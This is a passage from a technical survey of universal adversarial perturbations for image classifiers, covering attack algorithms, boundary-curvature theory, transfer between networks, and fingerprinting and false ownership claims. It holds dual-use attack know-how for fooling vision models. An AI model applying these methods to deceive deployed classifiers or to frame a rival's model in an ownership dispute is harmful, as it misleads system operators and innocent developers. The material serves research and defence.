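If a new step points against the current pattern, the cosine is negative and the pattern may shrink, undoing earlier progress. Fast-UAP keeps the loop but changes step 3. Among the steps that would change the image's label, it looks for the one closest in direction to the current pattern, even if a shorter step would also change the label.

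This rule would do badly on images A and B. Starting from (1, 0), it would continue in the same direction to (1.67, 0), a longer perturbation than either result of the original algorithm. On seven real networks, however, Fast-UAP raised the fooling rate by an average of 6.6 points, for instance from 81.5% to 90.7% on DenseNet-121. It took about 1,500 seconds to reach a 60% fooling rate on that network, compared with 5,100 for the original algorithm. On ResNet-50, it reached 60% with about 2,500 images instead of 6,500.

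Dai and Shu left open why aligned steps raise the fooling rate. One possible reason is that there is no benefit to keeping a universal perturbation below its size limit, and aligned steps reach that limit faster. Under the l-infinity limit of 10, the perturbation can grow until every entry is 10 or −10, but small steps that partly cancel make it grow slowly.

### Following the gradient for many images at once

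Most newer methods do without the boundary search. They treat the pattern as something to train, much as one trains a network, and maximise the average loss over the images:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \xi} \ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i+v),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f(x_i + v) stands for the network's scores on the perturbed image, and y_i for the image's original label. The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y_i. It is close to 0 when that probability is near 1, and grows as the probability falls.

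The standard method, SPGD, which Shafahi and colleagues published in 2020, takes a batch of images, adds the current pattern to each, and computes how the average loss changes with each entry of the pattern. It then moves every entry by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the limit. Liu, Zhong and colleagues used batches of 250 images and moved the entries by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale in each update, so 20 passes over 10,000 images made 800 updates. SPGD also caps the loss of each image, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and an image that the pattern already fools could otherwise dominate the average.

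SPGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and Liu, Zhong and colleagues show how this loses information. If the gradient for one pixel is −0.01 on one batch and 1.00 on the next, the pixel moves down by one unit and then back up by one, even though the second gradient is a hundred times larger in magnitude. Their method, SGA, adds up the gradients from many small batches and takes the sign of the total. On VGG-16, with the same cross-entropy loss, this raised the fooling rate from 93.5% to 98.0%.

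Zhang, Benz and colleagues replace the loss with cosine similarity. They adjust the pattern so that adding it to an image changes the direction of the network's list of raw class scores as much as possible. The method doesn't need correct labels. It reached 97.4% on VGG-16 and 90.2% on ResNet-152.

Comparing results across papers mixes the effect of the loss with that of the training procedure. To separate them, Weng and colleagues trained patterns with six losses under one procedure, making five passes over 20,000 images. The table gives the average fooling rates on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 for training images from ImageNet and from COCO, a separate collection of photographs.

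| What the training does | ImageNet images | COCO images |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the cosine similarity of the scores | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Raises the cross-entropy | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Raises the cross-entropy of the change in scores | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Raises activity in the network's inner layers | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Reduces the original class's lead over its closest rival | 88.3% | 77.5% |
| Pushes each image towards its least likely class | 87.9% | 85.4% |

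All six losses worked well with ImageNet images, so the exact loss seems to matter less than the switch from single images to batches. Pushing images towards their least likely class worked worst, which supports DeepFool's premise that nearby boundaries are easier to cross. But the loss closest to DeepFool's aim, which reduces the original class's lead over the next most likely class, ranked second to last, and its performance dropped the most when the images came from outside ImageNet.

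### Generators, methods without data and evolutionary search

A generative method trains a second network, the generator, to produce the pattern. In GAP, which Poursaeed and colleagues published in 2018, the generator turns random noise into a pattern, and a scaling step keeps that pattern within the limit. Training adjusts the generator's weights so that its patterns mislead the classifier. NAG, from the same year, also rewards the generator for varied patterns, so one trained generator can supply many different ones.

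Generators once gave the best results, but training the pattern directly now gives better ones and doesn't need the extra network. Weng and colleagues report rates of up to 98.9% for their generator, averaged over three networks, but this generator produces a different perturbation for each photograph it takes as input, so its perturbations are not universal by the definition used here.

Data-free methods use no photographs at all. One common approach makes the network's inner layers respond as strongly as possible to noise z plus the pattern, by minimising

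$$-\,\mathbb{E}_z \sum_{i} \log \|A_i(z+v)\|_2$$

where A_i is the list of outputs of layer i. The excessive activity drowns out the signals that the network would normally use to recognise an object. The earliest such method, from 2017, changed only 47.1% of VGG-16's labels.

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, improved on it using the finding that a network responds to a universal perturbation as it would to a picture. They add noise to the unfinished pattern, cut out random regions, enlarge them and use them as training images. They also give more weight to the images that the pattern affects least. Their average fooling rate on five networks was 89.95%. The original DeepFool-based algorithm, which learned from 10,000 real photographs, averaged 82.5% on the same list of networks in its own paper (counting CaffeNet as AlexNet,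 which it closely resembles).

Evolutionary search doesn't need gradients either, only the network's outputs. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, start with a population of up to 50 candidate patterns. In each generation they select the better candidates, mix the entries of pairs of them and replace a few entries at random. They judge a pattern Δ by

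$$\text{fitness} = \Gamma(\Delta) - \lambda \max(0,\ \|\Delta\| - \epsilon)$$

where Γ measures how often the network misclassifies the perturbed images, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding the size limit ε. The limit tightens as the search goes on, from 85 to 35 on the scale of the network's normalised inputs. The candidates face a batch of 64 images, which changes every four generations so that they don't adapt to one batch.

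After 64 generations, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 40.6%. An earlier evolutionary method needed 1,408 generations to lower it to 44.6%, and its pattern was far more visible.

This result is hard to compare with the others because accuracy and fooling rate are different measures. At least 29% of the labels must have changed. The true share is probably higher, because images that GoogLeNet already got wrong can change label too, but it is unlikely to be much above 60%. The pattern was not especially small either. Wang and colleagues put its mean squared error below 50, and a value of 50 would mean a typical change of 7 per number and an l2 norm of about 2,700. The gradient methods change far more labels, so evolutionary search makes sense mainly for someone who cannot compute gradients, which the owner of a protected model can do.

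### How the DeepFool-based algorithm compares now

Zhang, Xu and colleagues provide the most recent comparison under one setup, with an l-infinity limit of 10 and patterns trained on either 10,000 or 500 images. Their method, DM-UAP, makes the task harder during training. For each batch, it adjusts a copy of the network and then the images to raise the network's confidence in the original labels, then updates the pattern. They intended this partly to help patterns work on other networks. The table averages their fooling rates on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with each network tested on a pattern made for it.

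| Method | How it updates the pattern | 10,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm (2016) | Shortest step across the boundary, one image at a time | 69.4% | 27.1% |
| GAP (2018) | Trains a generator | 81.9% | 56.5% |
| SPGD (2020) | Raises the average loss of a batch | 91.7% | 60.4% |
| AT-UAP (2022) | Raises the loss on images altered to be harder to fool | 94.7% | 86.6% |
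| SGA (2023) | Adds up gradients before taking their signs | 94.5% | 77.9% |
| DM-UAP (2025) | Raises the loss on altered images and an altered network | 95.9% | 92.3% |

The original algorithm comes last in both columns. Its 69.4% is probably too low, given the poor GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 results in this rerun, but even the 82.5% reported in its own paper is more than 13 points below DM-UAP. The gap is much wider with 500 images, where the rerun by Liu, Zhong and colleagues found a similar average for the original algorithm, 28.7%. The ranking among the newest methods is less certain because the inventors of one of them ran the comparison.

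DeepFool's speed on single images doesn't carry over to this task either. The original algorithm handles one image at a time and may have to repeat the search for each, whereas a gradient method updates the whole pattern after a single pass over a batch. Zhang, Benz and colleagues report that the original algorithm needs several hours on one graphics card, while their cosine method takes about a minute for 1,000 updates. The stronger methods are slower than the cosine method; Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 28 minutes for SPGD on VGG-16 and two hours and 21 minutes for DM-UAP.

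Researchers still use the old algorithm outside image recognition. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, applied it to networks that recognise radio transmitters by small hardware flaws. They chose DeepFool for the inner step because it finds the boundary effectively and always gives the same result under the same conditions. The complete algorithm's result also depends on the order of the samples.

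Other researchers have kept the original algorithm's loop but not its minimum-distance search. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) attacks network intrusion detection systems. Its algorithm also shuffles the samples, skips those whose label has already changed and projects the perturbation after every addition, but it takes steps of fixed length along a gradient instead of searching for the shortest way across the boundary.

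## Why one network has many universal perturbations

Because the original algorithm's result depends on the order of the images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could shuffle them to see how much universal perturbations for one network differ. They computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet from different orderings and compared every pair by the normalised inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

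$$\cos\theta = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|_2\,\|w\|_2}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two perturbations point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. None of the ten pairs had a cosine above 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees.

A small cosine is normal in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.0026 here, so a cosine of 0.1 would be almost 40 times the typical value. If the perturbations came from a much smaller subspace of m dimensions, the typical cosine would be about 1/√m, or 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.05 for 400. The five perturbations could therefore be nearly perpendicular and still come from a tiny part of the space of possible images.

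### How different the patterns are

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their five perturbations looked somewhat alike, but took the small cosines between them as a sign of diversity. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, judged perturbations found by reshuffling the training images to be very similar and set out to find more varied ones. They trained a generator that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation, rewarding it when two of its perturbations led the classifier to different class probabilities for the same image.

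They then drew 100 perturbations for each network, with an l-infinity limit of 10. The fooling rate averaged 96.4% on CaffeNet and 90.4% on GoogLeNet, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points on both. When they moved in small steps from one set of ten numbers to another, the pattern changed gradually and the fooling rate stayed high throughout. So at least some of the valid perturbations form continuous regions rather than isolated points.

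More variety made the perturbations less effective. On ResNet-50, Mopuri and colleagues increased the weight of the variety reward a hundredfold. The number of labels that made up 95% of the network's predictions rose from 253 to 348, while the fooling rate fell from 89.0% to 76.3%.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, doubt that the inner product is the right measure of diversity. For example, if you shift a pattern of regular stripes sideways by a quarter of their spacing, its inner product with the original drops to about zero, although the stripes are otherwise the same.

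Park and colleagues argue that a universal perturbation should still be universal after it is shifted. The perturbation should work on a shifted photograph, since that is still an ordinary photograph. Shifting the perturbed photograph back gives the original photograph plus a shifted perturbation, and a network that largely ignores shifts will respond to both versions in the same way. They tested this on a ResNet-18 with perturbations designed to make it predict "bird". Perturbations made for single images dropped to the chance level of 10% when shifted by more than eight pixels, while universal perturbations kept part of their effect.

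Several universal perturbations computed for the same target class from different starting points also looked alike. Penalising similar responses in the network's inner layers mostly moved the same motifs to other places in the image. These perturbations targeted a chosen class, unlike the five for GoogLeNet, but untargeted perturbations also push most images towards a few labels. One network clearly has a great many universal perturbations, but probably far fewer distinct kinds of pattern.

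### Directions shared by many images

A true minimum perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's normal, the direction in which the boundary faces near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed minimum perturbations r(x) for many images on CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \ \cdots\ \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right]$$

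A singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the sum of the columns' squared components is largest, then the direction with the largest sum among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Each sum is the square of the corresponding singular value.

In the earlier example, images A and B had normals (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The squared singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, so the first direction accounts for 80% of the total. That direction is parallel to (1, 0.5), the shortest vector that fooled the network on both images.

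Only the first singular value would be above zero if all the normals were parallel, as they are for a linear classifier with two classes, while the values would fall slowly if the normals were random. CaffeNet's values fell quickly, which suggests that most of its normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. However, the columns may only approximate the true normals, because DeepFool's perturbations can be far from perpendicular to the boundary.

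To test the idea, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace of the top 100 singular directions and added it to images they had not used to find those directions. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for random vectors from the whole image space and 85% for the algorithm's perturbation.

The subspace helps so much because a random vector drawn from it has a much larger component along the normals it contains. Roughly, a random vector of length 2,000 in 150,000 dimensions typically has a component of about 2,000/√150,000, or 5, along any given normal. If the vector comes from a 100-dimensional subspace that contains the normal, the typical component is 2,000/√100, or 200. That is enough to reach CaffeNet's boundary, which is very roughly 50 to 135 away from a typical image, provided the component points towards the boundary. The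 algorithm does better than a random draw because it searches for a direction that works on most images.

Singular vectors can also serve as perturbations themselves. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) took them from Jacobian matrices, which describe how the outputs of a network layer respond to small changes in the image. Their method needs relatively few images.

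Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, give a proof of why this works for two classes. They scale the gradient at each image to length 1 and find the directions in which these gradients vary most. If the top few directions capture a variance of s, out of a possible 1, then the share of images whose gradient has a component of at least α within those directions is at least

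$$1 - \frac{1-s}{1-\alpha^2}$$

With s = 0.8 and α = 0.5, this is 73% of images. A perturbation made from the top directions can then change the label of many of these images, if they are close enough to the boundary and their gradients are strong and change slowly.

### Flat and curved boundaries

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves two theorems about when small universal perturbations exist. One treats the boundary near each image as flat, and the other treats it as curved. For simplicity, both assume that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary.

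The flat theorem requires the normals to lie almost entirely in a shared subspace of m dimensions, so that each has a component of length at least 1 − τ there. A vector v then exists with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\tau)}$$

that changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ of the images when it is either added or subtracted (e is about 2.718). The theorem has to allow both signs because a vector that moves one image towards a flat boundary may move another away from it.

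The proof draws v at random from the subspace and shows that, on average, it works on a share 1 − δ of the images. At least one vector must do as well as the average, so a suitable v exists. Many others must do nearly as well. If random vectors work on 90% of the images on average, at least half of them must work on 80% or more, or the average would be lower.

The curved theorem requires shared directions in which the boundary has positive curvature, meaning that it bends around the image, but assumes nothing about the normals. Suppose the nearest boundary point is one unit above an image. If the boundary is flat and horizontal, moving the image left or right never reaches it. If the boundary is a circle of radius 5 enclosing the image, its centre is 4 units below the image, and moving 3 units left or right reaches the boundary because 3² + 4² = 5². A perturbation at right angles to the normal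 can therefore reach a curved boundary with either sign.

More precisely, the theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, all but a share β of the directions have a curvature of at least κ. A vector v then exists with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

that changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images, and this time addition alone is enough. The table gives both bounds for δ = 0.2 and τ = 0, as multiples of the distance to the boundary. The curvature of 0.1 is only an illustration.

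| Dimensions of the shared subspace | Flat bound | Curved bound, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 82 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 261 | 3.8 |

As the number of dimensions increases, the flat bound grows because a random vector has less of its length along each normal. The curved bound shrinks because a random vector is less likely to have a large component pointing away from the boundary.

On CaffeNet, the l2 limit of 2,000 is only about 15 to 40 times the distance to the boundary. According to the 2017 analysis, the normals of deep networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the flat bound would be above 261 times that distance, far too large to explain why perturbations within the limit work so well. Shared positive curvature can explain why small universal perturbations exist and why they are so varied, because almost any vector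 from the curved subspace works, and two such vectors are usually close to perpendicular.

### Evidence for the shared curved directions

To find these directions in a real network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of a LeNet's decision boundary near 100 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the directions with the highest average curvature. Near 1,000 other images, the boundary was also positively curved along these directions on average, as long as the directions spanned only a small subspace.

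Random vectors from the curved subspace, scaled to a fifth of the length at which random noise fools most images, changed nearly 85% of the labels. The original algorithm's perturbation changed about as many, but needed at least 2,000 training images to do so. Vectors from a subspace of normals changed fewer labels. The cosine between two perturbations from the curved subspace was below 0.1, as in the GoogLeNet experiment.

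The original algorithm's perturbations for LeNet and CaffeNet also followed strongly curved directions, although the algorithm does not look for curvature. In the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) likewise report that universal perturbations lie mostly in the shared curved directions. They add that a curved boundary isn't always easier to cross than a flat one, since what counts is its distance from the image. (Two of the reviewers had also worked on the 2017 analysis.)

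The variety of perturbations may also explain why an early defence failed, because a network trained to resist some perturbations can remain vulnerable to others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues further trained the network VGG-F on images to which they had added ten different universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still changed the network's label for 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before this training. After a second round of the same training, the next perturbation changed 80.0%.

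Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, computed the curved directions separately for each class and found that networks use them to classify ordinary images. Moving almost any image along a positively curved direction for "frog" made a CIFAR-10 network predict "frog". Moving frog images along negatively curved directions made it predict other classes, while flat directions had almost no effect. In many cases, the networks remained accurate when given only the images' components along a fairly small number of strongly curved directions.

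This would explain why a universal perturbation makes the network assign most images to a few dominant labels, since its direction is associated with particular classes. It also means that the network cannot stop responding to these directions without losing accuracy.

The curvature measured in these experiments is approximate, because a ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces and its exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. Jetley and colleagues point out that researchers estimate curvature from how much the gradient changes over a short distance, which in effect smooths the boundary.

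Dohmatob and colleagues object that the curved theorem's assumptions are hard to check, because they concern the exact nearest boundary point for every image. They also offer a different explanation, which needs no special directions at all. Suppose that the images of one class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and that anything outside the ball gets another label. Moving all the images by ε in any direction then takes at least this share of them out of the ball:

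$$1 - e^{-d\varepsilon^2/8}$$

In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so even a small move is enough to change a point's label. In this ball model, with 150,000 dimensions and a relative move of ε = 0.04, practically every label would change. But random vectors of about this relative size changed few of CaffeNet's labels, so the ball model does not describe natural images well.

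The most recent measurements complicate the positive-curvature account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) developed a new curvature measure, checked it on simple shapes and applied it to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Every boundary point they examined had both positively and negatively curved directions. In networks without adversarial training, the average curvature near natural images tended to be negative, even among the directions in which the boundary was closest.

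The boundary therefore does not simply wrap around each image. The theorem for curved boundaries can still hold, because it needs positive curvature only in a subspace shared across images, whereas Paiton and colleagues chose the directions separately for each image. They also found that an image can be pushed across the boundary in many directions. Among 50 mutually perpendicular directions per image, the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from the nearest to the furthest.

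### Recomputing a perturbation on a suspect model

An owner can compute one universal perturbation on the protected model, store it, and add it to the test images sent to every suspect model. The test depends on how the suspect responds to that vector, so it doesn't matter how many other vectors would work equally well.

However, an investigator can't reliably identify a copied model by computing a new perturbation on the suspect and checking whether it matches the stored one. A cosine of 0.05 between the two would not be evidence that the suspect is independent, because the five perturbations for the same GoogLeNet differed just as much. The investigator could expect an identical vector only if the suspect were an exact copy and the computation used the same images in the same order. Computing the gradients would also require the suspect's weights, which the investigator could more easily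 compare directly. Comparing whole subspaces would at least avoid relying on a single vector.

A dishonest model owner could also draw hundreds of perturbations from a generator like the one in *NAG*, try them all on a rival's model and present only the most incriminating result. Registering the chosen perturbation before the test, as *FIT-Print* proposes for fingerprints, would prevent this.

A match on a second perturbation may add little to an honest owner's evidence, because the two results would not be independent. Two perturbations for VGG-16 failed on largely the same images.

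## When a perturbation made for one network fools others

A universal perturbation computed for one network can also change the labels given by many others, which is called transfer. Transfer helps an attacker, who can compute a perturbation on their own model and use it against a service whose workings they can't see. It is a problem for an owner who wants to use the perturbation as a fingerprint, because an independent model that responds to it as the protected model does may look like a copy.

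### How well perturbations transfer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation for each of six networks, with an l-infinity limit of 10, and tested each one unchanged on the other five networks.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Lowest rate on another network | Highest rate on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% (VGG-16, VGG-19) | 71.8% (CaffeNet) |
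| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% (VGG-16, VGG-19) | 74.0% (VGG-F) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% (VGG-16) | 46.2% (VGG-F) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% (CaffeNet) | 73.1% (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) | 73.5% (VGG-16) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% (VGG-19) | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) |

"Universal adversarial perturbations" called the perturbations "doubly universal" because they work across images and, to some extent, across networks. They transferred best between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

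Newer methods have raised some of these rates much more than others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used DM-UAP, the 2025 method that alters the network and the images during training, to compute a perturbation for VGG-19. It changed 95.5% of VGG-16's labels and 59.9% of GoogLeNet's. On ResNet-152 it changed 55.8%, slightly fewer than the 58.0% in the original experiment.

The data-free method of Lee and colleagues transfers even better. On the same five networks, its perturbations changed an average of 70.4% of the labels from networks they were not computed on, compared with 64.3% for DM-UAP. The perturbation computed on ResNet-152 changed 85.7% of that network's labels and 88.6% of VGG-16's. An independent model can therefore have a higher fooling rate than the protected model.

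All of these are convolutional networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over the image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues computed perturbations on transformers and tested them on the five CNNs. The average fooling rate was 54.6% for perturbations computed on ViT-B, but only 39.5% for those computed on DeiT-B.

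Transfer in the opposite direction, from CNNs to transformers, looks weaker. Lee and colleagues computed a perturbation on ConvNeXt-B, a recent CNN. It changed 86.6% of that network's labels and 59.5% of the labels of the five older CNNs, but only 13.9% of the labels of DeiT3, a transformer. However, their method was designed for CNNs, and even a perturbation computed on DeiT3 changed only 9.5% of its labels. Transfer to DeiT3 may therefore be low more because the method works poorly on transformers than because the two kinds of network have little in common.

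Perturbations made for single images transfer between CNNs and transformers more easily than universal ones do. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025), attacks computed on the CNN ResNet-50 succeeded on 75.5% of images against ViT and 71.3% against Swin, another transformer, compared with 88.8% to 98.0% against three other CNNs. Success also depends on the source network. The same method reached only 54.0% against ViT and 45.8% against Swin when the attacks were computed on Inception-v3, also a CNN. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that attacks from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 succeeded much less often than attacks from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3.

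Attacks computed on transformers can often fool both CNNs and other transformers. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports success rates of 85.2% on ResNet-50, 90.1% on VGG-16 and 85.4% on ViT-B/16 for attacks computed on Swin. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between transformers and 72% to 82.4% between CNNs. These attacks fit a new perturbation to every image, so their rates are probably higher than a universal perturbation would achieve.

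### Why the same pattern works on different networks

One explanation is shared training data, since the ImageNet networks all learned from the same photographs. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that helps separate the effects of data and architecture. They split CIFAR-10 and a set of ten ImageNet classes each into halves with no images in common. They made adversarial examples with one model and measured how often an independent model gave the same wrong label.

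| What the two models shared | CIFAR-10 | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither architecture nor training images | 94.3% | 72.6% |
| Architecture only | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Training images only | 99.0% | 84.6% |

Perturbations transferred more often between models trained on the same images, but they also transferred between models trained on different photographs of the same kinds of object. The experiment used perturbations made for single images and optimised for transfer, so its transfer rates don't apply to ordinary universal perturbations. It also didn't test models trained on different kinds of image.

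Another explanation is that the decision boundaries of different networks have similar geometry. The strong transfer between VGG-16 and VGG-19 fits this idea, but similarity alone can't explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other. In the DM-UAP experiments, the ResNet-152 perturbation changed 81.5% of VGG-16's labels, while the VGG-16 perturbation changed only 50.0% of ResNet-152's. The distance from the images to the second network's boundary probably matters as well, because a perturbation that points in a useful direction still fails if it is too small to cross the boundary.

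A third possibility is that the patterns contain features that networks associate with real objects. Lee and colleagues gave DenseNet-121 a perturbation as an input image, and the network labelled it "safe". Enlarged crops from the same perturbation received labels such as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Brain coral was also VGG-16's dominant label under the universal perturbation described earlier, but this overlap is only suggestive because it involves a single class.

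Lee and colleagues also rotated, rescaled and shuffled their training material. Doing this to random noise made the resulting perturbations less effective, but doing it to crops of the unfinished perturbation made them more effective, including on other networks. One would expect this if the crops contained something like the content of a picture, which remains recognisable when rotated or rescaled.

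*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) looked for shared features inside the networks. It added fog-like patterns to satellite and aerial images, then used a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment to compare the resulting changes in the inner layers of different networks. The changes were consistent across networks, which the paper offers as the reason the fog transfers so well. This evidence is correlational, and the fog is smooth and natural-looking, unlike most universal perturbations.

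The three explanations are compatible. Networks that learn from similar data may learn similar features, and those features help determine where the boundaries lie. But the explanations lead to different predictions about the new labels. Two networks should both label the images "brain coral" if the pattern contains a feature that both recognise as coral, but they may give different wrong labels if the pattern only pushes images across the closest boundary.

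### Raising transfer on purpose

A simple way to make a perturbation transfer is to optimise it on the average loss of several models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this with AlexNet and VGG-16. Their perturbation changed 66.3% of GoogLeNet's labels, compared with 54.0% for one made on AlexNet alone and 57.2% for one made on VGG-16 alone. On ResNet-152, the gain over VGG-16 alone was only 1.5 points. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) optimised perturbations for single images over several transformers and reached an average success rate of 88.3% on CNNs, with a larger l-infinity limit of 16.

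Every extra model adds to the cost of each update. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, reduce this cost by using only a few models at a time. Their targets are CLIP encoders, networks trained on pictures with captions that turn each image into a list of numbers describing its content. The universal perturbation should make this list point in as different a direction as possible from the list for the original image. At each step, the algorithm gives every encoder i a priority score:

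$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

R_i is a running average of the loss on encoder i, which is high when the perturbation has little effect on that encoder. The second term is large for encoders that the algorithm has rarely selected. Here n_i is the number of times the algorithm has selected encoder i, and n is the total number of selections across all encoders. The algorithm then updates the perturbation on the encoders with the highest scores.

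Huang and colleagues used collections of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and selected 4, 8 and 16 per step. Transfer improved as the collection grew. The perturbations also disrupted larger systems that use CLIP to caption images or answer questions about them. The selection rule was not the main reason for the success, which suggests the variety of encoders mattered more.

DM-UAP gets variety from a single model. It trains the perturbation v against altered weights θ* and images x* that lower the loss for the original labels y:

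$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \xi} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^*+v),\,y_i\big), \qquad (\theta_i^*,x_i^*) = \arg\min_{\substack{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho\\ \|x'-x_i\|_2\le r}} L\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),\,y_i\big)$$

The limits ρ and r keep the altered network and images close to the originals, and they widen with each pass so that the task starts easy and gets harder. The algorithm adjusts the weights for ten steps and then the images for ten steps. Reversing the order sometimes made the result worse than making no adjustments, probably because the network then adapts to unnatural images.

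The next table uses results from Zhang, Xu and colleagues to give each perturbation's average fooling rate on the four networks that were not used to compute it.

| Method | 10,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 39.8% | 19.8% |
| SPGD | 56.1% | 32.2% |
| AT-UAP | 57.7% | 48.7% |
| SGA | 61.2% | 47.8% |
| DM-UAP | 64.3% | 59.4% |

The reported average gain of DM-UAP over SGA with 500 images is 12.1 points, but that average includes the network used to compute the perturbation. On the other four networks, the gain is 11.5 points.

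When an owner tests suspect models by their fooling rates, every gain in this table makes the perturbation less specific to the owner's model. An owner who uses the strongest published attack as a fingerprint may therefore end up with a perturbation that fools nearly everyone's model.

### Does transfer rule out identification?

Concluding that a perturbation cannot identify a model because it transfers to others requires assuming that it has a high fooling rate on independent models, that fooling rates don't distinguish copies from those models, and that the owner can observe only fooling rates.

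The transfer results support the assumption about independent models for most pairs of CNNs, but much less clearly for transformers. They also give good reason to distrust any test based on the fooling rate. The perturbation made for ResNet-152 changed more labels on VGG-16 than on ResNet-152 itself, so no threshold could accept ResNet-152 and reject VGG-16.

The owner also sees the new labels. Suppose an owner adds a universal perturbation to 100 images, and the protected model changes its label on 60 of them. The owner then tests an independent model and a fine-tuned copy, both of which agree with the protected model on the original images.

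| | Independent model | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Images whose label changes | 60 | 58 |
| Of these, images whose label also changes on the protected model | 45 | 56 |
| Of these, images with the same new label as on the protected model | 9 | 50 |

The independent model has the same fooling rate as the protected model, and the copy's is slightly lower. But the copy reproduces 50 of the protected model's 60 new labels (83%), while the independent model reproduces only nine (15%). The owner should leave out the images whose labels didn't change on the protected model, because any competent classifier may agree on those. Including them would add 25 matches to the independent model's total.

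Real models may not separate this clearly. Two independent models could agree on dozens of images if they share a dominant label, and on almost none if they don't. Sixty matching labels are therefore not 60 independent pieces of evidence. Adding more images doesn't fix this, so the owner has to test the perturbation on many independent models. Full lists of class scores contain more information than labels, and the fingerprint by Peng and colleagues compares models by their scores.

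Research on single-image attacks gives some reason to expect that networks fooled by the same perturbation will give different wrong labels. Making another model give a chosen wrong label is much harder than causing any error. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), the improved attack made three transformers give a randomly chosen label in only 1.0% to 7.7% of cases on average. Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed that different models tended to give the same wrong label on CIFAR-10 but different ones on ImageNet. Both tests used ten classes, so the number of labels doesn't explain the difference.

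With enough effort, however, an attacker can make independent models agree even on a chosen label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this for 87.6% of images from the ten ImageNet classes by optimising their examples using several other networks, with models that shared neither architecture nor training images. Differences in labels can therefore protect innocent developers from an honest owner's mistakes, but may not protect them from a dishonest owner.

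### False ownership claims

Liu, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a dishonest accuser could use transfer to claim someone else's model. In their set-up, the accuser registers a model, 100 test inputs and the expected wrong labels with a secure timestamp. A judge later sends the inputs to the suspect model and accepts the claim if the share of its outputs that match the registered labels exceeds a threshold. Because the timestamp has to predate the suspect model, the accuser must prepare inputs that will work on models that don't exist yet.

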